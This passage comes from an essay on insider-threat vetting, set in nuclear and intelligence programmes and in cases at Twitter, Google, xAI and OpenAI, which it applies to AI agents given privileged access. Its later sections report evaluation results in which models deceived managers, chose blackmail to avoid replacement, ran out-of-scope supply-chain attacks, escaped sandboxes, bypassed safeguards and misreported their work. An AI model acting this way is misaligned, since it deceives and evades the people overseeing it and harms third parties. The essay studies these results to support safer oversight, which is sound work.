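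People who lose certification get a more formal hearing than most employers offer. They can call witnesses and bring a lawyer at their own expense. They must show that the decision was clearly wrong or that extraordinary circumstances justify reversing it. The judge ignores evidence that they have recovered since and resolves doubt against them. These harsh terms seem defensible for somebody who handles nuclear explosives, but they would be much harder to defend for an engineer who edits system prompts.

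Before nominating a post that does not automatically fall under the programme, the rules require a manager to work out whether tighter physical or administrative controls would make certification unnecessary, and to introduce them if practicable. AI developers could easily copy this step. At Tarnside, a manager would first split the deployment engineer's role, then decide how closely to vet the people in each half.

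The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) sets the programme's rules to expire five years after 13 July 2026 unless the department extends them. The department says it aims to force regular reviews of old regulations.

### Soldiers and reactor staff

The American military's Personnel Reliability Program, a similar scheme for people who work with nuclear weapons, also combines initial checks of records and health with continuing observation. A certifying official decides whether each person is reliable enough, and starts decertification if that changes. According to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025), the official must give the person written reasons within 15 days. The person leaves nuclear duties while a more senior reviewing official considers the case, and that official can ask doctors, personnel staff and the person for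 an explanation. Decertification needs the reviewing official's approval.

Operators of civilian reactors have to vet a more mobile workforce, including contractors who may stay only briefly. Before letting someone into the protected parts of a plant without an escort, the operator investigates their background, arranges a psychological assessment and tests them for drugs and alcohol. Supervisors and colleagues then watch for changes in behaviour. The operator repeats some of the checks periodically, and a person who loses access can ask for a review.

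Reactor operators seem to publish more about their results than the weapons programmes do. The Department of Energy's rules require each site's medical director to send headquarters a yearly summary, but they do not require a public count of removals or the reasons for them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fitness-for-duty program performance data* requires reactor operators to compile drug and alcohol results separately for employees and contractors. These counts give some idea of what the tests find, though they are not a full record of who lost access.

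Using about 35 years of such data, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) reports that contractors test positive two to three times as often as plant employees. It therefore proposes to cut the random testing rate for most employees from 50% a year to 25%, while keeping the higher rate for contractors, reactor operators, guards and some supervisors. A 50% rate means a plant carries out half as many random tests in a year as it has workers. If the same person can be selected more than once, a worker has about a 39% chance of being tested at least once in a year at the 50% rate, and about a 22% chance at the 25% rate.

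The commission also reports that attempts to cheat the test make up 25 to 30% of the violations that plants identify each year. Most of the people caught tried to submit a substitute, such as synthetic urine. The true share must be higher, because the figures don't include successful cheats. The commission wants to let plants test saliva for every kind of check, since a collector can watch the person give the sample.

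Random testing works badly in a small group, because staff can spot the pattern and guess when the next test is due. The commission would require plants with few staff to join a shared testing pool run by an outside administrator. Tarnside has the same problem with its five release approvers. If the company audits one of them each month and never picks the same person twice in a row, they will soon work out that whoever was just audited is safe the next month.

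### From periodic to continuous vetting

Most American officials and contractors in sensitive jobs do not handle nuclear weapons, and the government used to reinvestigate them only every five or ten years. If a problem arises at a random point in the cycle, the next check is on average two and a half years away with a five-year cycle and five years away with a ten-year cycle. Under a reform called Trusted Workforce 2.0, which began in 2018, the government is replacing these reinvestigations with continuous vetting, in which automated systems check records such as arrests throughout a person's service and alert investigators. Investigators may then help the person with the problem, or suspend or revoke their clearance.

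The government stopped most periodic reinvestigations before it had enrolled its whole workforce in continuous vetting. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) records that the main investigating agency stopped offering reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions, when 78% of the workforce was enrolled. Only 54% of people in "public trust" posts, which carry significant responsibility without access to national security secrets, were enrolled, although the target had been full enrolment by September 2025. Some of those not enrolled may for now have neither kind of check. The council expects to enrol everyone by September 2028, and it rated its own progress on managing risk as "Poor".

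Much of the delay comes from the computer system behind the reform. Biometric Update's *Pentagon's background check overhaul drags into second decade* reports that this system was originally due to replace the older ones by 2019. GAO, the US Congress's auditor, found that initial Top Secret clearances took longer on average in 2025 than in 2022.

Continuous vetting also creates more work. The agency's stock of unfinished background investigations rose from 101,000 to 121,000 in one quarter of 2026, and the Performance Accountability Council attributes part of the increase to following up alerts. The base-rate problem applies here too, because most people with a new debt or an arrest will never betray anyone. If 4% of Tarnside's 160 role-holders triggered an alert each year, that would be six or seven people, few enough for the company to talk to each of them properly. A government with millions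 of people enrolled would have to investigate far more hurriedly.

Faster checks only help with problems that leave a record. A custodian of model weights who has become resentful, or who is being blackmailed, may still have a clean credit history. Of the schemes described here, those in which supervisors and colleagues are asked to report changes in behaviour are more likely to detect such problems.

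### What a clean record can show

A low number of disasters is weak evidence that these programmes work, because serious misuse is rare even without vetting. Suppose Tarnside's 160 role-holders went ten years without a serious case. If each of them had a one-in-a-thousand chance of misuse every year, there would still be about a 20% chance of seeing no cases in that time. At the usual 95% confidence level, 1,600 person-years without a case would only rule out yearly rates above about one in 530, nearly double the assumed rate.

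A nuclear site also has guards, locks and rules that forbid anyone to work alone with certain material, so if nobody steals a component, an observer cannot tell how much the psychological screening helped. Nobody can check what the people the programme removed would have done if they had stayed, either.

The number of inspection findings can fall because inspectors change their methods. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recorded 64 findings in its 2025 security inspections, 48% fewer than the year before. It attributed the fall partly to fewer problems in areas such as access control and partly to its own move towards a different style of inspection.

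Reactor operators do have a good way to test one part of their programme, the drug-testing laboratories. They send in samples with known contents, disguised as workers' samples, and every year these reveal unsatisfactory work, including drugs that a laboratory failed to detect. An AI developer could test its reporting system in a similar way. With the agreement of a few employees, it could stage a warning sign, such as an evaluator who starts asking for access she does not need, and see whether a report reaches anyone able to act on it.

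### Privacy, discrimination and hidden illness

The strictest programmes require people to give up much of their privacy. Their employer learns about their medication, drinking, debts and state of mind, and their colleagues have a duty to report concerns about them. Few software engineers have worked on these terms, and those with other offers may refuse. The terms seem reasonable for 12 custodians of model weights who accept them in exchange for a clear explanation and a fixed term. Extending them to 2,000 people would be intrusive and would produce so many trivial reports that the useful ones would be hard to find.

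Screening can also exclude some groups more than others, as ability tests tend to do to Black applicants in the United States. Psychologists used to think that employers could only avoid this by accepting much worse predictions. Berry, Lievens and colleagues, in *Insights from an updated personnel selection meta-analytic matrix*, used the revised validity figures and found that dropping ability tests from a set of selection methods generally caused little or no loss of accuracy and substantially reduced the disadvantage. Medical screening raises a similar problem for disabled people. The Department of Energy forbids its doctors and psychologists to assess anyone until the employer has supplied an analysis of the job's tasks, which should at least draw their attention to what the person has to do.

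Health rules may also lead people to hide illness, and those whom the programme most needs to hear from have the strongest reason to do so. A custodian with depression who sees a doctor must report the treatment and may lose the post, but can keep it by avoiding the doctor, at least until the illness becomes obvious. The department reduces this pressure by letting people refer themselves for evaluation and return after treatment for drug or alcohol problems, with unannounced tests for three years. Tarnside could go further by guaranteeing an equally paid job without privileged access to anyone who steps down because of their health.

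## Cases of people who misused authorised access

Vetting programmes publish little about the people they remove, but courts, inquiries and journalists have described in detail some of the people vetting missed. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan (2014) draw ten lessons from such cases in nuclear sites, armies, intelligence agencies and banks. They write that insiders carried out or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known.

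### Lessons from nuclear and intelligence insiders

Years of good service are weak evidence that someone will stay loyal. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, a trusted, long-serving employee of a Russian nuclear plant, stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. In 1984, after the government of Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi had attacked Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple, officials suggested moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer edge of her compound. She refused for fear of looking sectarian, and that October two of them, including her personal favourite, killed her. Bunn and Sagan conclude that leaders should not overrule security staff for personal or political reasons. Moving the guards might well have saved her, but like the American nationality rule of June 2026, it would have treated every member of a group as a suspect.

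An honest employee can also suddenly become a threat if criminals coerce them. In 2004 thieves stole £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland by kidnapping the families of the two managers who were needed to open the vault. Requiring two people gave no protection because one gang could coerce both managers, and background checks would not have helped either.

Warnings often exist but don't reach anyone who acts on them. Major Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009, had defended suicide bombers to colleagues and superiors for years. Removing him would have taken a lot of work, and the army was short of people with his training. It kept detailed files on officers only at the base where they served and destroyed them when the officers moved. The evaluations passed on with Hasan were all favourable. Two counter-terrorism teams each believed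 the other was monitoring his messages to a foreign extremist.

Flattering references can therefore come from people who want to get rid of someone. A manager at Tarnside with a difficult engineer might warmly recommend him for the weights team, and a rule against appointing friends would not prevent this. Tarnside could reduce the problem by letting the weights team read the engineer's full record and speak to colleagues his manager did not choose.

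Insiders can also study the controls. Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst who spied for Russia, searched the bureau's own database for his name to learn whether anyone was investigating him. Employers sometimes undermine their own controls. Wackenhut, the contractor that guarded the Y-12 nuclear weapons site in Tennessee, told its guards up to three weeks in advance which buildings mock attackers would target. Until 2003 the guards scored "outstanding" in these exercises, and the scores brought $2.2 million in bonuses. An AI developer that planted bad requests to test its approvers would also learn little if the approvers' manager knew the date and had a bonus that depended on the result.

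### Bruce Ivins and the anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States and sickened 17 others. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland, had prepared and posted them alone. He died of an overdose in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment, so the case against him never went to trial.

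The laboratory hired Ivins in 1980. A court-ordered panel, made up mostly of psychiatrists, later reviewed his medical records and found a long history of mental illness that would have disqualified him from a security clearance, and so from working with anthrax. According to CBS News' *Panel*, he left this history off his medical forms. He did give investigators the name of a psychiatrist who had seen a dangerous side of him about a year before he was hired, but nobody interviewed her.

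Ivins had access to anthrax through his job. The US Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) traces the mailed spores to a flask that he created and maintained, and cites his suspicious hours in the laboratory just before each mailing. ProPublica's *Secret reports with security spotty many had access to anthrax* reports that the FBI ruled out as many as 419 other people who might have had access to the flask or to spores Ivins had shared. Outside inspectors found that new staff could handle dangerous germs before their background checks were finished, and that one personnel database included 80 people who had left and omitted 213 current staff.

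Better records might not have revealed a theft. The inspectors noted that a malicious worker could take a few drops from the flask and grow more, leaving the flask apparently untouched. Similarly, a thief can copy model weights and leave the original in place.

Investigators spent years on the case and suspected another scientist, Steven Hatfill, whom genetic evidence later cleared. The military gave Ivins a security clearance in September 2004, three years after the letters. CBS News reports that in November 2007, after the FBI had raided his house, the Army withdrew his access to the strain of anthrax used in the letters. CBS also reports that the Army suspended him from all its laboratories the following March because he had not reported an accident promptly.

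The laboratory adopted much stricter rules in 2003, including closer tracking of its germs and regular medical, mental health and behavioural screening of staff. Periodic reinvestigation became compulsory only in 2009.

Some doubt remains about whether Ivins sent the letters. The National Research Council found the spores in them consistent with those in his flask, but did not consider the link definitive. ProPublica describes the FBI's case as largely circumstantial. The panel also had the benefit of hindsight when it assessed his clearance, since its members knew what he was accused of when they read his records. Still, interviewing a psychiatrist whom the candidate has named is an ordinary precaution and would have taken little effort.

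If Ivins did send the letters, loyalty checks would probably have missed him. Bunn and Sagan think he wanted to revive interest in the threat of anthrax, on which his career depended, and did not intend to kill many people. An AI researcher might similarly stage a dangerous incident to win money or attention for safety work, believing it would do more good than harm.

### Data taken from Twitter and Google

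In 2019 American prosecutors accused two former Twitter employees of passing information about users to Saudi Arabia. Ahmad Abouammo had managed relations with prominent users in the Middle East, and Ali Alzabarah was an engineer who helped keep the site running. Prosecutors said the company's systems let both men see users' private information, though neither needed it for his job. Alzabarah allegedly looked up more than 6,000 accounts in 2015, including those of critics of the Saudi government.

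Twitter confronted Alzabarah that December and sent him home. Prosecutors said he flew to Saudi Arabia the next day. A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022 of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent, among other offences, but the trial did not settle the allegations against Alzabarah, who was out of the court's reach. It is unclear how much Twitter tightened access afterwards. Peiter Zatko, its former head of security, alleged in 2022 that about half the staff still had access to sensitive live systems, but the company disputed his account.

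Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019, and his work gave him access to confidential designs for the computers that train its AI models. San Jose Inside's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* describes the evidence at his January 2026 trial. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 confidential pages to his personal account on Google's cloud service. Around June 2022 he was discussing a senior post at a Chinese technology company, and by early 2023 he had founded his own. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

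Ding hid some of the warning signs. Prosecutors said he did not tell Google about either company, and that he had an intern use his identification card so he would seem to be at the office while he was in China (Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*). The original 2024 indictment also alleged that he pasted material into a note-taking program and turned the notes into new files before uploading them, which helped him avoid immediate detection. He still worked at Google in December 2023, when he downloaded the material to his own computer.

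The jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence could not show that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stand, though Ding is appealing. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports a sentence of 12 months less one day. The coverage focuses on his punishment and includes little about any change in access at Google.

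Ding's lawyers argued that many Google employees and contractors could see much of the material (Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026)). The jury rejected the defence, but wide internal access still makes it harder for a company to find out who leaked a file and to persuade a court that the file was secret.

### Edits to Grok's instructions

In May 2025, someone caused the "white genocide" replies from xAI's Grok by editing its live system prompt, which makes this the clearest misuse of privileged control among the cases here. The person didn't need to take anything from xAI to do it.

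xAI had already had a warning in February 2025, when users discovered an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had recently come from OpenAI, and said the employee had made the change without asking because they thought it would help. xAI removed the instruction, but three months later, by its own account, someone got round its review process again.

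After the second episode, xAI said it would publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and have staff monitor the model's answers around the clock. The promise about review matters most. It is more reliable if the system rejects any change that a second person hasn't approved, because a policy alone depends on everyone following it. Publishing the prompts helps outsiders only if the published text matches the prompts in use.

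xAI did not publicly identify the person behind the May change, and outsiders have only the company's word that it was unauthorised. A company in this position has an obvious reason to blame a rogue employee, and an executive who gave an embarrassing order would have the same reason. A permanent record of who made each change and who approved it, open to an outside auditor, would help to settle the question.

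### The recording device at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a former OpenAI engineer, faces one charge of intercepting oral communications. He has pleaded not guilty, and no jury has yet heard the evidence.

The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) gives the prosecution's original account. OpenAI had employed Alfozan since July 2025. On about 30 September 2026, staff found a recording device, wrapped in toilet paper, in a USB port behind a television in an executive meeting room. The company concluded that it had been there for about two days. Security cameras had recorded Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to enter it or join meetings there. He was arrested on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day.

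His ordinary access to internal tools allegedly helped him choose the room. According to the FBI affidavit, about six weeks before staff found the device, he asked an AI agent OpenAI provides to employees which meeting rooms held six or more people and where outside partners usually met (Gioino, 2026, *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*). Prosecutors also cited internal searches about OpenAI's meetings with Saudi officials (CBS News, *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*).

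A new employee arranging a meeting could ask the same questions about rooms. Blocking those questions would annoy thousands of people and might achieve little, because anyone can watch where visitors go. Searches about the company's dealings with a particular government are easier to restrict, since few engineers need that information. An internal agent should at least refuse to reveal anything the person asking could not look up directly.

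The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026) describes a filing of 23 November in which prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's computer. Dozens were recordings of conversations at OpenAI throughout September, many of them about possible trade secrets. Prosecutors said he had sorted the files by date, kept AI-written transcripts of some recordings and apparently uploaded some of them to an online storage service. If OpenAI is right that the device was installed on about 28 September, the earlier recordings must have come from something else. According to the affidavit, OpenAI had been unable to recover any files from the device's own memory card.

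The suggestion of spying is much weaker than the charge of recording. Prosecutors say Alfozan was in frequent contact with people connected to the Saudi government, and that a member of the royal family tried to recruit him for an AI venture. But they told the court in November that they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. At a hearing on 24 November, a prosecutor said investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer. Judge Alex Tse nevertheless released him on a $1 million bond, saying there was currently "no spy story" before the court.

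Alfozan's lawyers say he has no covert ties to the Saudi government. Prosecutors pointed to his family's one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia as a sign that he planned to flee. The defence replied that he had bought the tickets more than two weeks before the alleged installation, for a stay during his paternity leave. It also said he had a citizenship interview scheduled for the following month (AP's *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room*). His trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to seek a delay.

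OpenAI said it had no indication that the accused employee had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data (ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026)). Even if prosecutors prove everything they allege, he would be an insider who stole conversations, not one who misused privileged control. Reports of wide access to OpenAI's code concern a different weakness, because the company had already barred him from the room in this case.

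### Which safeguard would have mattered most

The table gives a rough judgement for each case. "Reporting" covers both colleagues who raise concerns and systems that alert security staff.

| Case | Better selection | Narrower access | Faster reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivins, if the FBI was right | Probably mattered most: one interview might have excluded him | He needed the spores, but a rule against working alone might have helped | Might have ended his access sooner |
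| Twitter | No clear sign that it would have helped | Mattered most: prosecutors said the jobs did not require the data | Would have reduced the number of accounts exposed |
| Ding | Would have helped little: the known outside ties came about three years after hiring | Might have reduced what he could take | Mattered most: the uploads lasted about a year |
| Grok | Impossible to judge without knowing who it was | Mattered most: one person could put an edit live | Users noticed quickly, but only after the replies were public |
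| OpenAI, if the allegations are true | No clear sign that it would have helped | He already lacked permission to use the room | Mattered most: the recordings cover much of September |

Better selection seems decisive only in the case of Ivins, whose guilt is uncertain. A nationality rule would have worked especially badly, because American export law would not have treated Ding, Alfozan or Abouammo as a foreign person. Ding and Alfozan were permanent residents of the United States before the events in question, and Abouammo was an American citizen.

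The choice between narrower access and faster reporting depends on how quickly the harm happens. If Ding took files at a steady rate, an alert after one month would have prevented about eleven-twelfths of the loss. If a custodian copied the model weights, an alert a month later would prevent none of the loss, so access limits matter more for the weights. Slow corruption of a model's training data is more like Ding's case, because early detection could still save most of the data.

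### Cases that nobody hears about

Everyone in these cases had passed whatever selection their employer used, which makes selection look less effective than it is. Suppose that 100 would-be thieves apply for jobs at AI developers. Vetting rejects 90, access limits stop eight of the remaining ten, and two succeed. Both known thieves passed the vetting, so vetting seems useless, even though it stopped 90 thieves and the access limits stopped eight.

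These cases also leave out insiders who were never caught, and who probably differ from those who were. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of computer sabotage in which 97% of the insiders had worried a supervisor or colleague beforehand. That figure may be high partly because insiders who show warning signs are more likely to be caught. If half of all malicious insiders showed warning signs, and employers caught 80% of those but only 10% of the others, then 89% of the insiders they caught would have shown signs. The study also cannot show how many loyal employees worried their colleagues in the same way.

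Uneven publicity also skews this set of cases. A company may quietly dismiss an employee who misused access, while a suspected link to a foreign government brings in the FBI and the press. This may partly explain why three of the five cases involve Saudi Arabia or China and none involves resentment over pay or computing resources.

Nuclear operators routinely share reports of safety incidents, and Bunn and Sagan want them to do the same for security incidents. AI developers could pool anonymous reports of their own security incidents, including attempts that their controls blocked. They could also audit a few randomly chosen role-holders each year. Tarnside, which has 160 role-holders, would almost never find a thief this way, but it might well find engineers opening files they didn't need for their work.

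## Tests of AI models before they receive privileged access

The employers in these insider cases could have interviewed old colleagues, read medical records or asked about outside jobs. A developer about to give an AI model access to its training code has no such history to check. But unlike an employer assessing an engineer, the developer can put the model in the same tempting situation a thousand times and count how often it misbehaves.

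### Adapting personnel security

Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, ask how much of personnel security, the practice of vetting and monitoring staff, would work on AI. They define an insider as someone who betrays an organisation's trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and they think this definition applies equally well to an AI system. They judge trustworthiness by benign intentions, integrity, competence and consistency. The last three apply to AI reasonably well, but it is less clear what it would mean for a model to have benign intentions.

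None of the usual checks on a job applicant transfers directly, so Martin and Mercer look for the nearest counterparts. Each has a weakness:

| Check on a person | Nearest counterpart for a model | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| CV | The model card, which describes the model's purpose and test results | The developer usually writes it |
| Criminal record | A register of misconduct, which a public body could keep | A new model has no entries |
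| Nationality | Where the developer designed and trained the model | It reveals little about behaviour |
| Associates and debts | The data and values that shaped the model | Nobody can read all the data |
| Psychological assessment | Tests of honesty and personality | Researchers do not agree on how to interpret the personality results |

The analogy is most useful for deciding when to test. Martin and Mercer note that most known human insiders turned against their employer after joining, and a model can also change after deployment. New training data may alter its behaviour, well-meaning developers may gradually rewrite its instructions, and an outsider may insert malicious ones. Tarnside would be safer vetting each updated model like a new applicant, because nobody can reliably predict which behaviours a round of training will change.

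Pistillo and colleagues make similar proposals for US government agencies, which already run AI models on classified networks. US rules on insider threats mostly refer to "a person" or "personnel", so they may not cover AI models. Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing each model under the conditions of its intended use, monitoring it for as long as it is in service, and defining which behaviours would disqualify it. If a model showed any of these behaviours, officials would contain it, revoke its access and hold a formal review.

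Fixed grounds for disqualification suit models better than people, because a strict rule can ruin a person's career but a model has no career to lose. But suspending one model stops every agent that runs on it. If all 200 of Tarnside's training agents shared a model, managers would have a strong reason to excuse the first violation. Someone outside the training team should therefore have the authority to apply the rule.

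### One decision, four hundred agents

The risk from AI models differs from the risk from people because a company can copy a model, though Pistillo and colleagues call the two risks "functionally indistinguishable". The harm to the employer may well be the same in either case.

Suppose Tarnside gives privileged control to 400 people, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of turning malicious this year. The expected number of cases is 0.4, with about a 94% chance of none or one. Now suppose it uses 400 agents running on one model, which has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a hidden flaw that makes every copy misbehave. The expected number is still 0.4, but there is a 99.9% chance of no cases and a 0.1% chance of 400 at once. If the model has the flaw, approval by a second copy would give little protection.

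Copying also makes thorough testing practical. A company that spends a month examining one model has in effect examined all 400 agents, but it would have to examine each engineer separately.

Tarnside has to specify exactly what it has approved. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model with different safeguards. An agent's behaviour may also depend on its instructions and tools. If Tarnside tests a model as a code reviewer and then lets it start training runs, the original result may no longer apply.

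Fear of prison or disgrace deters some people, but it is unclear whether anyone could meaningfully hold a model accountable. Martin and Mercer suggest deterring the outsiders who might try to manipulate a model.

### Tests in staged jobs

A simulated job is the closest thing to a probation period for an AI model. Martin and Mercer describe an experiment in which a model working as a stock trader received an insider tip. It traded on the tip despite knowing that the company disapproved of insider trading, then consistently hid the real reason from its manager. They doubt that this shows an intention to deceive in the human sense, and suggest that the model may have missed an implication that most people would find obvious. The difference matters for an access decision mainly because it affects the remedy. Clearer instructions might fix a misunderstanding, but they would be a poor defence against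 a model with its own aims.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) used a similar design on models from several developers. Each model handled email at a fictional company and learned that it faced replacement or that the company's goals conflicted with its own. The emails also contained material the model could use for blackmail. In the best-known version, several leading models of the time chose blackmail in most runs. The researchers had deliberately left the models few harmless ways to get what they wanted, so the rates are weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary office work. Those models are now out of date, but the study helped establish the idea of testing a model as a potential insider threat.

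The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published a more relevant result in September 2026. Before the public release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, AISI gave the model a simulated security test and recorded whether it attacked software outside the test's scope. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports how often each model completed a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people rely on:

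| Model | Runs with a completed out-of-scope attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | None |

The test involved no live systems, and AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block this kind of activity. The figures therefore measure what the model would attempt without that protection, which is useful to a company deciding whether to give it wide access, but they do not estimate how often a customer would see such an attack. When AISI tried stricter instructions that limited the test to a list of local systems, Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets.

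Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A human contractor might also read that reply as permission to continue, but hardly as permission to deceive developers with fake identities, as Astra did. This result suggests that Tarnside's system should refuse an agent's request if no authorised person answers it.

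Rates from different tests are hard to compare. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported in July that every model AISI had tested on its cybersecurity evaluations at least sometimes tried to cheat. AISI counts it as cheating when a model pursues its goal by doing something that the rules expressly forbid or that falls outside the test's scope. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 12.6%, twice its rate in the September test, but the July figure counts any attempt to cheat, while the September figure counts only completed attacks of one kind.

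AISI says the main limitation is that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently. But agents do sometimes misbehave outside simulations. In another exercise, AISI found unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI used information from earlier incidents to design the September test, and it says that how to find failures no previous model has shown is still an unsolved problem.

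### What developers report

Developers usually deploy a model internally before releasing it, so the decision that matters most for privileged control comes early. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the company's review process before internal deployment as part of a longer argument about misaligned models in high-stakes settings. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe undetected misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally is very unlikely. It also argues that its safeguards would probably limit the damage in many of the remaining cases.

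Anthropic judges such misalignment "very unlikely" based on four arguments, each of which leads it to conclude only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The arguments draw on its earlier models, adversarially designed training, how it trained the current models, and tests of those models. Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one if they would fail for different reasons, just as two approvers protect a company better when their errors are unrelated. Anthropic's confidence in its earlier models presumably rests partly on similar tests, so the arguments probably overlap somewhat.

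Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, raised the company's estimate of the risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. The company deserves credit for revising its estimate, but it did so after events had exposed a weakness in the earlier assessment.

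For Mythos 5.2, which came out in November, Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Most of the tasks could only be solved by escaping it, so a well-behaved model would usually have to give up. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports how often each model used credentials or files placed outside the sandbox:

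| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The fall from 39% to 3.1% is far too large to be due to chance. The difference between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 is about four scenarios in 1,800, which could easily be chance. Even at 3.1%, Mythos 5.2 crossed the boundary in roughly 56 scenarios. AISI, METR and Frontier Design also tested the underlying model before its release.

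OpenAI has tried to make its tests resemble ordinary work. It says it ran GPT-6 Astra in a simulation based on tasks from the company's internal use of Codex, its coding agent. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one flagged case Astra altered a deployment script to bypass a production safeguard, and in another it used a service credential to read Slack messages. Astra had fewer flags for misalignment overall than Sol, but more for searching for credentials.

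Suppose Tarnside's 400 privileged agents each complete 75 tasks a day, or 30,000 in all. At the rate in OpenAI's simulation, Astra would produce about 19 serious flags a day. A small team could investigate that many, and ignoring them would be unsafe.

OpenAI's simulation suggests that Astra is better behaved than Sol, but AISI's suggests that it is worse. Both could be right, because OpenAI tested everyday coding while AISI set a hacking challenge with some of the protections turned off. A company should give more weight to OpenAI's result when choosing a model to review code, and to AISI's when choosing one to hunt for security flaws. The disagreement is good evidence for Pistillo and colleagues' recommendation to test each model for its particular use.

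### The model that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model did not accurately disclose what it had done in some tests. The model also tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to perform without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorisation, or on how it told users about its work.

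The model's strengths contributed to the problem. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing, but in some cases it used outside tools even when this could be unsafe. Jain said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

A company that chooses agents by how many tasks they finish can easily choose the wrong one. Suppose Tarnside has 30,000 tasks a day, and one agent would complete 90% of them and overstep its authority in 2%, while another would complete 80% and overstep in 0.2%. The first, more persistent agent would finish 3,000 more tasks a day but overstep 540 more times. It is the better choice only if an average overstep does less harm than about five and a half finished tasks do good. That may be true when the agent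 is tidying documentation, but it is very unlikely when the agent is changing training code.

OpenAI's decision shows that a leading developer will give up a planned release because a model does not respect its limits. Jain said that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users, but she gave no figure for that bar, so the decision was discretionary. Setting the higher bar for released models looks questionable where privileged control is concerned, because an agent inside the company, unlike a customer's agent, may be able to alter the next model. The company can watch its own agents more closely, which is a reason to test them differently but not less strictly.

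OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026)). According to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. It is the first model OpenAI has released externally after finding that it met the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. The omissions would matter at Tarnside if an agent wrote the summary that the five release approvers read. The approvers should at least be able to see the test results themselves.

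### What a clean test proves

Suppose that a model misbehaves in a share *p* of runs, independently each time. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A clean result would be surprising at the usual 5% level if *p* were above

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large. With 1,000 clean runs, the true rate could still be nearly 0.3%. That would mean about 90 failures in 30,000 runs, or one day's work for Tarnside's agents.

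| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures in 30,000 tasks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 885 |
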